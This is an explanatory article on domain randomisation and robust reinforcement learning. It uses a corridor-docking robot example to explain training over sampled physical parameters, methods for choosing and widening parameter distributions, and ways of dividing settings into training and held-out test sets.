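# Domain randomisation and robust reinforcement learning: training over sampled environment parameters and testing on held-out settings

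## Policies, environment parameters and held-out tests

Domain randomisation trains a controller in simulation when nobody knows the exact physical properties of the world it will later work in. The controller practises in many simulated environments, with quantities such as mass, friction and delay drawn at random for each practice run. The technique belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Engineers use domain randomisation mostly for robots, because trial and error on hardware is slow and can break things. They want the controller to be robust, meaning that it keeps performing well when these quantities change. They check this with a held-out test, in which they run the finished controller in environments that played no part in producing it.

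### A robot that brakes too late

In a simple example, a simulated wheeled robot has to drive down a corridor and stop on a charging dock. The simulation runs at twenty time steps a second, and the robot's *state* at each step is its distance from the dock and its speed. A *policy* is the rule that picks an *action* given the state, in this case how hard to drive or brake the wheels. The policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts its weights. After each action the simulator computes the next state and a *reward*, a number that measures how well the task is going. Here the reward is −1 for each step until the robot rests on the dock, with a further −100 if it hits the wall 30 centimetres behind the dock. One run from start to finish is an *episode*, and the sum of its rewards is the *return*. Many authors discount this sum by multiplying the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$,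 with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so that early rewards count for more. This setup is called a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action.

The robot's mass $m$ and friction coefficient $\mu$ affect how quickly it can stop. Its motors and its tyres' grip both limit braking, so with maximum motor braking force $F$ and gravity $g$, its maximum deceleration is the smaller of $F/m$ and $\mu g$. The pair $(m, \mu)$ is the *parameter vector*, or *setting*, of this environment. Suppose the designer's best guess, the *nominal setting*, is $m = 10$ kg and $\mu = 0.8$, and the motors can brake with 40 newtons. The motors then limit deceleration to 4 m/s², so the robot stops from its top speed of 2 m/s in half a metre.

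The robot loses a point at every step, so training at the nominal setting favours braking as late as possible. The best policy there drives at full speed until half a metre from the dock. If the floor is wet and $\mu$ falls to 0.2, the deceleration drops to about 2 m/s², stopping takes a metre, and the robot hits the wall at roughly 0.9 m/s. The policy has accurate readings of position and speed throughout, but by the time they show the skid, no action can prevent the crash. A 10 kg load on a dry floor has the same effect, because $F/m$ also falls to 2 m/s².

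Training worked as intended here, because the policy is optimal for the one environment it was trained in. Real simulators also have errors that a policy can exploit. In their review, *Robot Learning From Randomized Simulations*, Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2022) give the example of friction, which simulators often underestimate. The learned motor commands can then be too weak to get the real robot moving at all. They also warn that errors in estimated parameters can make the real system unstable, which is dangerous for anyone nearby.

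### A family of environments

A simulator whose setting can vary is a family of Markov decision processes, one for each setting. Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015) named such families in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*. Their "context" is a hidden static parameter on which the dynamics and rewards depend, and their example was a website whose visitors behave differently according to age, location and device. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use the term more broadly. A context can be the seed that generates a video game level, or a vector of physical parameters, and everything except the set of available actions may depend on it. The context must stay fixed within an episode but can change between episodes.

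The policy may or may not observe the context, which here means the floor's friction and the robot's load. In practice it usually does not, since the robot has a speedometer but no friction meter. A policy that reacts only to the present state must then use one compromise for all floors and loads. A policy with memory can do better by inferring the context from how the robot responds. Slow acceleration suggests a heavy load, and braking briefly halfway down the corridor would reveal the floor's grip.

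### The objective

Domain randomisation trains one policy for the whole family. In the notation of Muratore and colleagues, lightly simplified, it looks for the policy weights $\theta$ that maximise

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p(\xi)}\left[\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p(\tau\mid\theta,\xi)}\left[\;\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\right]\right]$$

The sum is the discounted return of one episode of $T$ steps, where $s_t$, $a_t$ and $r(s_t,a_t)$ are the state, action and reward at step $t$. The inner average $\mathbb{E}_{\tau}$ is over the trajectories $\tau$ (full sequences of states and actions) that the policy can produce at one setting $\xi$, because episodes vary by chance even when the setting is fixed. The outer average $\mathbb{E}_{\xi}$, which ordinary reinforcement learning does not have, is over settings weighted by $p(\xi)$, the *uncertainty distribution*, which represents the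 designer's uncertainty. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) treats $p$ as a Bayesian prior over simulators.

The training program estimates these averages by sampling. It draws a setting from $p$, keeps it fixed for one episode, records the return, and repeats with a new draw, adjusting the weights as episodes accumulate.

The outer average can favour a policy that crashes on every wet floor if wet floors are rare enough. Suppose each episode starts 5.5 metres from the dock with the robot already at top speed. The late-braking policy takes 60 steps on a dry floor, for a return of −60, and crashes on a wet one, for a return of about −160. A cautious policy that starts braking a metre from the dock takes 65 steps on either floor, for a return of −65. If a share $q$ of floors is wet, the late-braking policy averages $-60-100q$ and the cautious policy averages −65.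 The cautious policy therefore has the higher average when one floor in ten is wet (−65 against −70), but the late-braking policy does when one in fifty is wet (−62 against −65).

So a policy can maximise this objective and still fail completely at some settings. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) point out in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* that a good average may come from giving up performance on one set of parameters to gain it on another. One response was EPOpt, a variant that optimises only over the worst-performing share of settings. In the example, the cautious policy is more robust but loses five steps on every dry floor. This is a small case of the conservatism that *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions as a possible drawback of a wide distribution.

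### Ignorance and chance

The outer average covers uncertainty about values that stay fixed while the robot rolls down the corridor, such as its mass, which the designer may not know. Errors in the position sensor differ at every step, so they belong in the inner average. Mixing up the two kinds of uncertainty changes what the policy learns.

*Physical AI* (2026) recommends resampling each parameter on the timescale at which it really varies. If a programmer redraws the floor friction at every time step, slippery and grippy moments partly cancel over a braking run of ten or twenty steps. The policy then never practises on a floor that is slippery from end to end, which is the case that makes it crash. Vinitsky and colleagues describe a similar problem with wind. A walking robot that trains against random gusts from north and south can learn that the wind cancels on average, which leaves it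 unprepared for a strong wind that keeps blowing from one side. Redrawing at every step can also create motion that no real system has. In an example from Muratore and colleagues, the cubes in a stack change size at every step, so they lose contact or overlap and the simulator has to keep moving them. Muratore and colleagues also acknowledge that redrawing once per episode, the most common practice, has no rigorous theoretical justification.

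The distinction also matters for testing. Running a thousand episodes at the nominal setting averages out the chance within episodes and gives a precise estimate of the return at that setting, but it gives no information about the return on a wet floor.

### Why training returns mislead

A designer who trains on fifty settings already has fifty returns to hand, and their average seems a natural measure of robustness. It is biased upwards, and the argument takes only a few lines. Write $\hat J(\theta)$ for a policy's average return over the training settings, and suppose these are independent draws from $p$. For a policy chosen in advance, $\hat J(\theta)$ is right on average: its expected value is $J(\theta)$. But training picks the policy $\hat\theta$ with the highest $\hat J$, so $\hat\theta$ scores at least as well on those fifty settings as the policy $\theta^*$ that is truly best under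 $J$. Average over all the ways the fifty settings could have fallen out and

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat J(\hat\theta)\big]\;\ge\;J(\theta^*)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\big[J(\hat\theta)\big].$$

On average, the training score is at least as high as the best possible policy could earn across the whole distribution $p$, and the policy that training picked can earn no more than that best policy. Muratore and colleagues call the gap between the training score and the best policy's score the simulation optimisation bias, and report that in expectation it shrinks as the number of training settings grows. Little of the bias should remain if the program draws a fresh setting for each of millions of episodes, but the training average still covers only the settings that $p$ covers.

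A *held-out setting* is a parameter vector not used for training or for any choice made before the final test. If held-out settings also come from $p$, the average return over them estimates $J(\hat\theta)$ without the upward bias, because $\hat\theta$ does not depend on them. The standard form is a *zero-shot test*, in which the policy's weights stay fixed. An *interpolation test* uses new settings inside the training range, and an *extrapolation test* uses new settings outside it. The *generalisation gap* is the average return on training settings minus the average return on held-out ones. Kirk and colleagues advise against relying on the gap alone, since a policy that acts at random does equally badly on both and so has a gap of about zero.

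In *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained policies for four simulated bodies, some on the default setting alone and others by domain randomisation over 26 settings. These settings varied torso mass and either floor friction or gravity, each from 0.1 to 3 times its default value. They tested both kinds of policy on 100 unseen settings from the same range. For policies trained only on the default setting, return on that setting rose steadily through training while return on the unseen settings stayed low.

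| Task | Return on unseen settings, trained on 1 setting | Return on unseen settings, trained on 26 settings |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 527 ± 83 | 907 ± 39 |
| Hopper | 622 ± 125 | 1,260 ± 298 |
| Half-cheetah | 2,563 ± 1,462 | 4,956 ± 1,759 |
| Ant | 2,155 ± 456 | 2,741 ± 511 |

The figures after the ± are standard deviations over five training runs. For the first two tasks, the difference is large relative to the standard deviations. For half-cheetah and ant, the ranges overlap, and five runs are too few to draw firm conclusions. The randomised policies also trained for longer (50 million steps rather than 30 million), though the single-setting policies had stopped improving by 30 million.

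### Other things called robustness

Authors use the word "robust" for several abilities that need separate tests. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025), a benchmark suite, groups disturbances by whether they affect the policy's observations, the actions sent to the motors, or the environment itself. Changes to a parameter vector such as $(m, \mu)$ are disturbances to the environment. A robot that can reach its dock on any floor may still miss it when its position sensor is noisy.

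Deliberate attacks are a separate case because the attacker chooses the most damaging disturbance. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses an attack that searches for the false observation that most changes the policy's choice of action. Vinitsky and colleagues train against a learned adversary that adds its own actions to the robot's, but note that such an adversary cannot imitate large changes in mass or friction. Resistance to this adversary is therefore weak evidence of resistance to those changes. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, recommends checking the nominal setting, held-out settings, sensor conditions and delays. Below, robustness means robustness to changes in the parameter vector unless stated otherwise.

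### Where the method came from

Random variation in simulators is older than deep learning. Jakobi and colleagues added noise to simulated sensors and actuators in 1995, and Muratore and colleagues credit them with arguably the first transfer of a learned controller from simulation to a real robot. More recent methods vary the parameters of the simulator itself.

The reference point for images is *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (Tobin, Fong and colleagues, 2017). They trained a network to locate simple geometric objects on a table, using only crude rendered images with random textures, lighting and camera positions. They hoped that, with enough variety, the real world would appear to the network as "just another variation". The error averaged about 1.5 cm on real photographs, compared with only 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated training images, and a robot using the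 detector picked up its target in 38 of 40 attempts. Tobin and colleagues had used a held-out set of simulated images, but they note that it could guard only against overfitting to the simulated data. The same limit applies to every held-out test run only in simulation.

Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, applied the idea to physics. They randomised 95 parameters while training a robot arm to push a puck to a target. Masses, friction and damping stayed fixed within an episode, while sensor noise and the time between actions changed at every step. A network without memory, trained without randomisation, failed in all 10 trials on the real arm. With randomisation, the same kind of network succeeded in 67% of 12 trials, and one with memory in 89% of 28. Peng and colleagues then retrained the network with memory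 several times, each time removing one source of variation. Success fell to 64% with fixed link masses, 48% with fixed puck friction, 29% with a fixed time between actions and 25% without sensor noise. The samples are small, but the two largest drops came from removing variation within episodes, so matching the real masses and friction would not have been enough.

Later practice follows a rough order. The designer first specifies which parameters vary and how widely, then divides the possible settings into those for training, those for making choices during development, and those for the final test. If there is time to run only a few settings, the designer selects them, for instance by clustering similar ones and keeping one from each group. The designer then trains the policy, scores it on the held-out settings, and interprets the scores, including how far they carry over to a real machine.

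## Choosing which parameters vary and how widely

The uncertainty distribution determines which robots and floors a policy is trained on, and usually also which ones it is tested on. A designer first picks the parameters that will vary, then sets their ranges, the shape of the distribution and any dependence between parameters. The ranges can come from judgement or from measurements of the real system, or the training program can widen them as the policy improves.

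### Finding the parameters that matter

Even a simple robot simulator has dozens of parameters that could vary. Lee lists masses and inertias, centre of mass, friction, damping, compliance (how far parts give under load), contact behaviour, sensor calibration and command delay. Lee advises identifying the ones that materially affect performance. Motor strength needs particular care because an electric motor's available torque typically falls as it spins faster. A simulator that allows full standstill torque at every speed can teach the policy to command motions the robot cannot make.

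A sensitivity check shows which candidate parameters matter. The designer trains a policy at the nominal setting, then changes one parameter at a time and records the return. The docking robot's late-braking policy starts to brake 50 cm from the dock and 80 cm from the wall. Lowering friction from 0.8 to 0.41 has no effect, because the motors rather than the tyres limit braking over that range. Below 0.41 the robot overshoots the dock, and below about 0.25 it hits the wall. Any mass above the nominal 10 kg also makes the robot overshoot, and above 16 kg it hits the wall.

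A designer who changed friction by only 10 or 20% would see no effect and might drop a parameter that causes crashes. The check therefore has to span the whole plausible range. It should also include some settings that change several parameters together, because the effect of one can depend on another. For example, with a 10 kg load the motors can brake at no more than 2 m/s², so friction makes no difference until it falls to about 0.2.

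A parameter change can lower the nominal policy's return even when randomising that parameter would not help. To check, the designer can retrain at the changed setting. If the new policy does much better there than the old one, the right behaviour depends on the parameter, and training on varied values may help. If it does no better, the parameter may make the task slower or harder for every policy.

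Parameters that look secondary can matter on hardware. In *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization*, Tiboni, Klink and colleagues (2023) built a task in which a robot arm pushes a box whose centre of mass is unknown. They report that varying the centre of mass alone was not enough for the real arm to operate smoothly. They also randomised the box's mass, the surface friction and 14 values for damping and friction in the arm's joints, for 17 parameters in all.

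### Ranges, shape and dependence

Data sheets, measurements and physical limits give a first range for each parameter. The shape of the distribution within that range also matters. If a mass can lie anywhere from 0.1 to 3 times its nominal value, uniform sampling puts 31% of settings below nominal, while uniform sampling on a logarithmic scale puts 68% there. A bell-shaped distribution puts most samples near the best guess and few in the corners of the parameter space. Tiboni and colleagues compared Gaussian distributions with a bounded family that can become uniform. They got similar success rates, though they suspect that the Gaussian version generalises worse near the corners.

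Randomising more parameters also effectively widens the distribution, because robots with every parameter near its nominal value become rare. With 17 independent uniform parameters, 83% of settings have at least one parameter in the outermost tenth of its range.

Sampling parameters independently also creates combinations that do not exist in reality. Suppose the docking robot comes in two versions, a 10 kg one whose motors brake with 40 newtons and a 20 kg one whose motors brake with 80. Both slow down at 4 m/s², so late braking suits both. If the program draws mass and braking force independently, a quarter of the episodes pair the heavy body with the weak motors. Late braking sends that robot into the wall, which brings the average for late braking down to about −85 over all episodes, against −65 for cautious braking. Training therefore favours cautious braking, which adds five steps to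 every docking by a real robot.

Lee warns in general terms that implausible combinations of parameters can teach a policy the wrong invariances. The program can easily avoid such combinations here by drawing the version first and then the mass and force that belong to it, or by drawing the mass and the ratio of force to mass.

### Ranges set by hand

Designers have usually chosen a separate uniform or Gaussian distribution for each parameter by judgement, and revised it when the policy failed on the robot. This needs no real-world data to start with, and anyone can see from the distributions which parameter values the policy was trained on.

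One theoretical guarantee for uniform randomisation weakens quickly as the designer adds candidate simulators. Suppose the real system is one of $M$ clearly distinguishable simulators and an episode has $H$ steps. Chen and colleagues bounded the return lost by training uniformly over all $M$, and *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* tightens their bound to the order of $M^3\log(MH)$. This is an upper bound, so real losses need not grow as the cube of $M$.

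Vuong, Vikram and colleagues (2019), in *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer*, measured how much the choice of parameter distribution could matter. They trained policies in one simulator and used a second to stand in for the real world. An outer search adjusted the mean and variance of each parameter, retrained the policy, and kept the adjustments that raised return in the second simulator. Compared with a default Gaussian, the tuned distribution raised return by an average of 102% for a one-legged hopper and 80% for a two-legged walker, over five runs each. The default was crude, with a variance of 1 for masses, damping and gravity alike, so part of the gain may come from replacing a poor default. Because the search tuned the distribution on the second simulator, that simulator could no longer serve as a held-out test.

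### Inferring the distribution from real data

Recordings of the real system can narrow the distribution before policy training begins. *BayesSim* (Ramos, Possas and Fox, 2019) treats this as Bayesian inference. It starts from a prior over settings and estimates the posterior, which is the distribution over settings given the recorded motion. Bayes' rule requires the probability of that motion at each setting, which a simulator usually cannot compute even though it can generate motions.

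BayesSim gets around the problem by learning the inverse relation from simulated examples. The program draws $N$ settings $\xi_n$, runs the same policy at each, and compresses each run into a short list of statistics $x_n$. These record how strongly changes in the state go together with the actions, and the mean and variance of those changes. It then fits a conditional distribution $q_\phi(\xi\mid x)$, a mixture of Gaussians whose weights, means and widths depend on $x$, by maximising

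$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log q_\phi(\xi_n\mid x_n).$$

Finally, it inserts the statistics $x^r$ of the real recording. If the settings came from a distribution $\tilde p$ other than the prior $p$, a correction factor gives the posterior:

$$\hat p(\xi\mid x^r)\;\propto\;\frac{p(\xi)}{\tilde p(\xi)}\,q_\phi(\xi\mid x^r).$$

The resulting posterior can include dependence between parameters. In a test with a pole balanced on a cart, the posterior had several peaks because a light, long pole and a heavy, short one could produce the same motion. Similarly, a recording of the docking robot braking on a dry floor would reveal the ratio of braking force to mass but neither value separately, so the posterior would be a narrow ridge along which force and mass increase together.

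Ramos and colleagues then compared policies trained on the posterior with policies trained on a uniform range of friction from 0.1 to 1. Training on the wide range worked very well when a robot arm pushed an object and could correct its course. When the arm had to slide a puck to a target with a single shove, policies trained on the wide range did very poorly, because no one shove suits every friction and the robot could not try again. Policies trained on the posterior did better at frictions near the true value. The "real" recordings in all these experiments came from the simulator, run at known parameters, so the experiments test the inference but not what happens when the simulator's equations are wrong.

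*Offline domain randomisation* also starts from a fixed set of recordings. DROID (2021) matched simulated motion to a single human demonstration. DROPO (2023) fitted both the centre and the width of a Gaussian over settings, and outperformed DROID, BayesSim and uniform ranges on standard benchmarks. The theory followed in 2025. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* takes $N$ recorded transitions, each a state $s_i$, an action $a_i$ and the next state $s_i'$, and studies the Gaussian $p_\phi$ that maximises

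$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p_\phi}\big[P_\xi(s_i'\mid s_i,a_i)\big],$$

where $P_\xi$ is the simulator's probability of the next state at setting $\xi$. The main theorem assumes that:

- some setting $\xi^*$ reproduces the real system exactly, and the recorded transitions are independent draws from it;
- the probability density of the next state is bounded and varies continuously with $\xi$;
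- the search covers a closed and bounded set of means and widths;
- every candidate Gaussian gives each recorded transition a density above some fixed positive number;
- only a distribution with all its weight on $\xi^*$ matches the real transition probabilities for the states and actions in the data.

As $N$ grows, the fitted mean then converges in probability to $\xi^*$ and the fitted width to zero. If the log-likelihood also changes at a bounded rate as the mean and width change, convergence is almost sure, meaning that with probability one the fit eventually comes within any chosen distance of the truth and stays there. The paper also relaxes some assumptions. For example, convergence in probability still holds under some dependence between successive transitions.

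With unlimited data, then, the method finds the one true setting and stops randomising. That is ideal for a robot whose mass is unknown but fixed. It is less useful for a robot that will work on many floors, because data from one floor can't be used to estimate how much the others vary. The designer also can't use the theorem to decide how wide the distribution should be when data are scarce. With only one recorded transition, the likelihood is highest when all the weight sits on whichever setting explains it best, so the fitted width is zero even though the designer has very little information about the true setting.

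The last assumption in the list fails whenever the data leave some parameter untested. If the docking robot has only ever braked on dry floors, every friction value above 0.41 would produce the same recordings. The paper shows that the fit then converges to the set of distributions that cannot be distinguished using the data, with no guarantee about which one it reaches. More dry-floor data would not help, so either the robot has to brake on a slippery floor or the designer has to keep a friction range chosen by judgement. This is consistent with Lee's advice to measure what can be measured and then randomise around the remaining uncertainty.

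### Widening the distribution automatically

Without real data, the training program can start with a narrow distribution and widen it as long as the policy performs well. OpenAI's automatic domain randomisation (2019), developed for a robot hand that manipulated a Rubik's cube, tested the policy at the edges of each parameter's range and moved an edge outwards when the return there was high enough. In *Learning Domain Randomization Distributions for Training Robust Locomotion Policies* (2019), Mozifian, Gamboa Higuera and colleagues instead began with a deliberately wide range and shifted sampling towards settings where the policy earned high returns, with a penalty for moving too far from the original range.

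DORAEMON, the method of Tiboni and colleagues, states the aim as a constrained optimisation. It looks for a policy with weights $\theta$ and a distribution $p_\phi$ that solve

$$\max_{\theta,\phi}\;\mathcal{H}(p_\phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr[\text{success}\mid\theta,\phi]\ge\alpha.$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy, a measure of spread that is largest when all allowed settings are equally likely. The designer defines success, for instance as a return above a threshold or a box within 3 cm of its target. Each parameter has its own Beta distribution, which covers a bounded range and can take many shapes. It starts as a narrow peak in the middle of that range.

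The program alternates between training the policy and updating the distribution. To judge a candidate distribution $p_{\phi'}$, it reuses the $K$ episodes it has just run under $p_\phi$ and reweights them:

$$\hat G(\phi')=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{p_{\phi'}(\xi_k)}{p_\phi(\xi_k)}\,\sigma_k,$$

where $\sigma_k$ is 1 if episode $k$ succeeded and 0 otherwise. This costs no extra simulation but becomes unreliable when the two distributions differ a lot, so a limit on their Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of that difference, keeps each update small. If success has fallen below $\alpha$, the program first moves to the nearby distribution with the highest estimated success, which can mean narrowing it again.

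Tiboni and colleagues illustrate DORAEMON with a cart that must hold its position on a frictionless slope. If its strongest push is $a_{\max}$ and its weight is $F_g$, it can hold only on slopes up to $\arcsin(a_{\max}/F_g)$. A cart that can push with half its weight can hold on slopes from −30 to 30 degrees, a third of the full range from −90 to 90. DORAEMON widened the distribution of slopes past the limit until only a share $\alpha$ of episodes succeeded, and the policies learned to hold the cart on every feasible slope.

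Tiboni and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5 in their main experiments, which keeps the median return above the success threshold. A very low return on an impossible setting counts as only one failure, whereas it could greatly lower an average. However, up to half the training episodes may fail, and the success rate does not show whether the settings in those episodes are impossible or the policy has not learned to handle them. On two of six simulated tasks, performance declined late in training, which Tiboni and colleagues attribute to harder or infeasible settings.

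On the real pushing task, DORAEMON succeeded in 60% of 30 attempts, compared with 47% for Mozifian and colleagues' method, 27% for automatic domain randomisation, and 13% for training at a single setting. DORAEMON's lead over the second-best method is only four attempts, too few to be sure the difference is real. A fixed uniform distribution over the full 17-parameter box clearly failed. It never succeeded on the real arm, and none of its ten policies learned anything useful.

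Independent Beta distributions that start in the middle cannot fit every solvable region. If solvable settings form a diagonal ridge, as with the two versions of the docking robot, independent distributions have to cover a box around it. If the centre of the box is impossible, training starts where nothing can succeed. *Flow-based Domain Randomization for Learning and Sequencing Robotic Skills* (Curtis, Li and colleagues, 2025) addressed both problems with GoFlow, which represents the distribution with a normalising flow. This is a neural network that turns simple random draws into draws from a complicated distribution through reversible steps, so the program can still compute the density at each setting. Vuong and colleagues had proposed such models in 2019 to capture dependence between parameters.

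GoFlow looks for the policy $\pi$ and distribution $p$ that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}[J_\xi(\pi)]+\lambda\,\mathcal{H}(p)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{old}}\,\|\,p),$$

where $J_\xi(\pi)$ is the policy's expected return at setting $\xi$. The first term draws the distribution towards settings with high returns, the second spreads it out, and the third discourages sudden changes. In each round the program trains the policy on draws from $p$, but estimates the first two terms from settings drawn uniformly over the whole box. Otherwise the distribution could collapse onto a small region and never receive evidence about the rest. The cost is extra test episodes, which DORAEMON avoids.

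Curtis and colleagues measured *coverage*, the share of 4,096 uniformly drawn settings on which a policy's return passes a threshold. They also recorded the average return over the worst tenth of settings.

| Task | Coverage, uniform | Coverage, DORAEMON | Coverage, GoFlow | Worst tenth, uniform | Worst tenth, GoFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 6.0% | 1.5% | 13.8% | −920 | −821 |
| Ant | 1.4% | 0.0% | 5.6% | 362 | 198 |
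| Quadcopter | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | −2.3 | −1.0 |
| Quadruped | 1.2% | 2.9% | 27.5% | 0.1 | −2.8 |
| Humanoid | 19.5% | 0.0% | 27.4% | 657 | 377 |
| Gear insertion | 0.0% | 1.2% | 3.5% | 8.6 | 14.2 |

GoFlow has the highest average coverage on every task, though on some the lead is within the noise of five runs. On three of the six tasks, its results in the worst tenth of cases are worse than those of uniform sampling, probably because it trains less on settings where returns are low. GoFlow therefore suits a designer who wants as many settings as possible to pass, but may not suit one who is more concerned about the worst cases. On a real gear-insertion task, Curtis and colleagues counted nine successes in ten trials for GoFlow, six for uniform sampling and five for DORAEMON, which is also a small sample.

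DORAEMON performed poorly here, but it beat uniform sampling throughout its own paper, which used different parameter ranges. Tiboni and colleagues centred their ranges on the nominal values, where the task is solvable. Curtis and colleagues deliberately chose large ranges with low coverage, including a quadruped body mass from 0 to 200. These methods remove much of the work of setting a distribution within the ranges, but someone still has to choose the ranges, and that choice can reverse the methods' ranking.

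### Settings that no policy can solve

A range that is too narrow leaves out conditions the robot will meet. Training over a range that is too wide can fail even if every setting in it is solvable, as with the single shove. Mozifian and colleagues call a task solvable at a given setting if some policy reaches the desired goal states there. At other settings, even a specialist, a policy trained on that setting alone, fails.

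The docking robot's stopping distance sets the lower limit on friction. The robot starts at 2 m/s, 5.8 metres from the wall, so below a friction of about 0.035 it crashes even if it brakes from the first step. If friction is sampled from 0 to 0.8, about 4% of floors are unsolvable. If a policy averages −65 on the other floors and about −160 on these, they lower its overall average by about four points, almost as much as cautious braking lowers the return on a dry floor. The worst-case return also becomes useless for comparing policies, since every policy crashes on the slipperiest floor.

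Where no formula exists, the designer can train a specialist on the suspect setting. If the specialist succeeds, the setting is solvable, but if it fails, the cause may be either the setting or the training. The designer should then repeat the run with new random seeds and longer training, and try starting from a policy that solves a neighbouring setting. Checking every setting this way takes a lot of simulation. Mozifian and colleagues used 4 billion simulation steps to train a separate policy at each point of a grid, against 12 million for their own method. Checking only the settings where the general policy fails would take far fewer steps.

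The range that a widening method settles on cannot replace this check, because it depends on the learner. With ordinary training, Mozifian and colleagues' method kept hopper torso sizes up to about 0.09. When training concentrated on the worst tenth of episodes, the upper limit rose to about 0.14. Physical limits also have to be set by hand, because a learner can succeed in simulated settings that are physically impossible. Mozifian and colleagues' initial ranges included negative sizes and negative friction. The method discarded negative torso sizes for the hopper but kept friction values from −3 to 3.

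### When the same distribution defines the test

Tiboni et al. and Curtis et al. both score their policies on uniform draws from the box of parameter values that bounds training. This allows a fair comparison between methods, but any mistake in choosing the box affects the score. A coverage of 1% for the quadcopter could mean either that the policy is poor or that almost every setting in the box is impossible.

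A range that is too narrow does more harm than one that is too wide, because the policy still scores well on held-out settings drawn from that range. If the designer of the docking robot overlooks wet floors and samples friction from 0.6 to 0.8, the late-braking policy will pass a thousand such settings and then hit the wall the first time the floor is wet.

The designer can guard against this by basing the test range on evidence about where the robot will work, and fixing it before any automatic method reshapes the training distribution. Any settings removed from the test as unsolvable should likewise be chosen by specialists or on the basis of physical limits, before anyone sees the final policy's scores, because a designer who chooses them afterwards can label every failure unsolvable.

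## Dividing parameter settings into training, validation and test sets

Once the designer has decided which conditions a policy should handle, they must choose which settings to train on and which to keep for testing. Whether a setting is usefully "held-out" depends on how far it lies from the training settings and whether its score influenced any choice before the final test. Being new means little by itself, because a simulator with continuous parameters never runs out of new settings. If the docking robot's training program draws friction uniformly between 0 and 0.8, the next draw will almost certainly be a value it has never used. After a million episodes, however, the nearest training value will usually be less than 0.000001 away, so a test there practically repeats a training episode.

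The distance between a new setting and a training setting should reflect differences in behaviour rather than in parameter values. For the late-braking robot, frictions of 0.45 and 0.8 are equivalent, but lowering friction from 0.3 to 0.2 turns an overshoot into a crash. Near-duplicates of training settings become rare when there are many parameters. A million uniform draws over the 17 parameters of Tiboni and colleagues' box-pushing task put an average of about one training setting in a region spanning 44% of each parameter's range. But a new setting may be close to a training setting in the few parameters that affect the return.

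### Ways to divide the settings

The simplest method is to draw the training and test sets independently from the same distribution. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) did this for CoinRun, a platform game that generates each level from a numerical seed. Because both sets came from the same distribution, the gap between training and test scores showed how much the policy had overfitted to its training levels. This kind of test does not measure performance on levels that the generator would never produce.

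Placing test values between training values guarantees a minimum distance between the two sets. Zhou, Pinto and Gupta (2019), in *Environment Probing Interaction Policies*, trained on five evenly spaced values of each parameter and tested on values offset by half a step. In their example, the training masses are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the test masses are 1.5, 2.5, 3.5, 4.5 and 5.5, the last of which lies outside the training range. Their one-legged hopper had eight varying parameters, and if all eight followed this pattern, 83% of test settings had at least one parameter beyond its training range. Dropping the highest test value of each parameter would have made it a pure interpolation test.

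Zhou and colleagues also trained a reference policy that received the true parameters as input. It averaged a return of 1,474 on the test settings, compared with 1,025 for an ordinary randomised policy and 414 for a policy trained on one setting. Much higher returns were therefore possible on those settings, so the settings alone cannot explain the ordinary policy's lower score.

A designer can also withhold a whole region. Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Adaptation to New Environments via Policy-Dynamics Value Functions*, varied the direction of a wind or water current in steps of 18 degrees. They trained on 15 consecutive directions and tested on the remaining five, so the middle test direction was 54 degrees from the nearest training direction. If they had picked the five at random, most would probably have been next to a training direction. A single policy trained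 on all 15 directions did reasonably well on those but poorly on the withheld ones.

*Generalization of Reinforcement Learners with Working and Episodic Memory* (2019) held out settings both within and beyond the training range. It trained agents on small and large versions of each memory task, where size meant, for example, the number of objects or the length of a delay, and then tested them on medium and extra-large versions. Scoring the two tests separately lets a designer distinguish a policy that fails on any new setting from one that fails only beyond its training range.

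The difficulty in an extrapolation test is deciding how far beyond the training range to go. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) requires only that the training and test distributions cover different sets of settings. In *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019) widened the test distribution in steps and added up the returns, so their score did not depend on one arbitrary distance.

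A policy can also fail when familiar values occur in new combinations. Suppose a new version of the docking robot sometimes has a quarter-second delay before its brakes respond. At 2 m/s, the delay adds half a metre to the stopping distance, and so does a wet floor. A policy that brakes a metre from the dock can handle either one alone. With both, the robot needs a metre and a half to stop and hits the wall at about 0.9 m/s. If training never combines the delay with a wet floor, a test has to include that combination to reveal the problem.

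Raileanu and colleagues came close to such a test with a simulated four-legged robot. In training, its ankles were short, medium or long in various combinations, while its upper legs were always medium. In the tests, both parts were short or long. A failure could therefore come from the new combinations or from upper-leg lengths absent from training.

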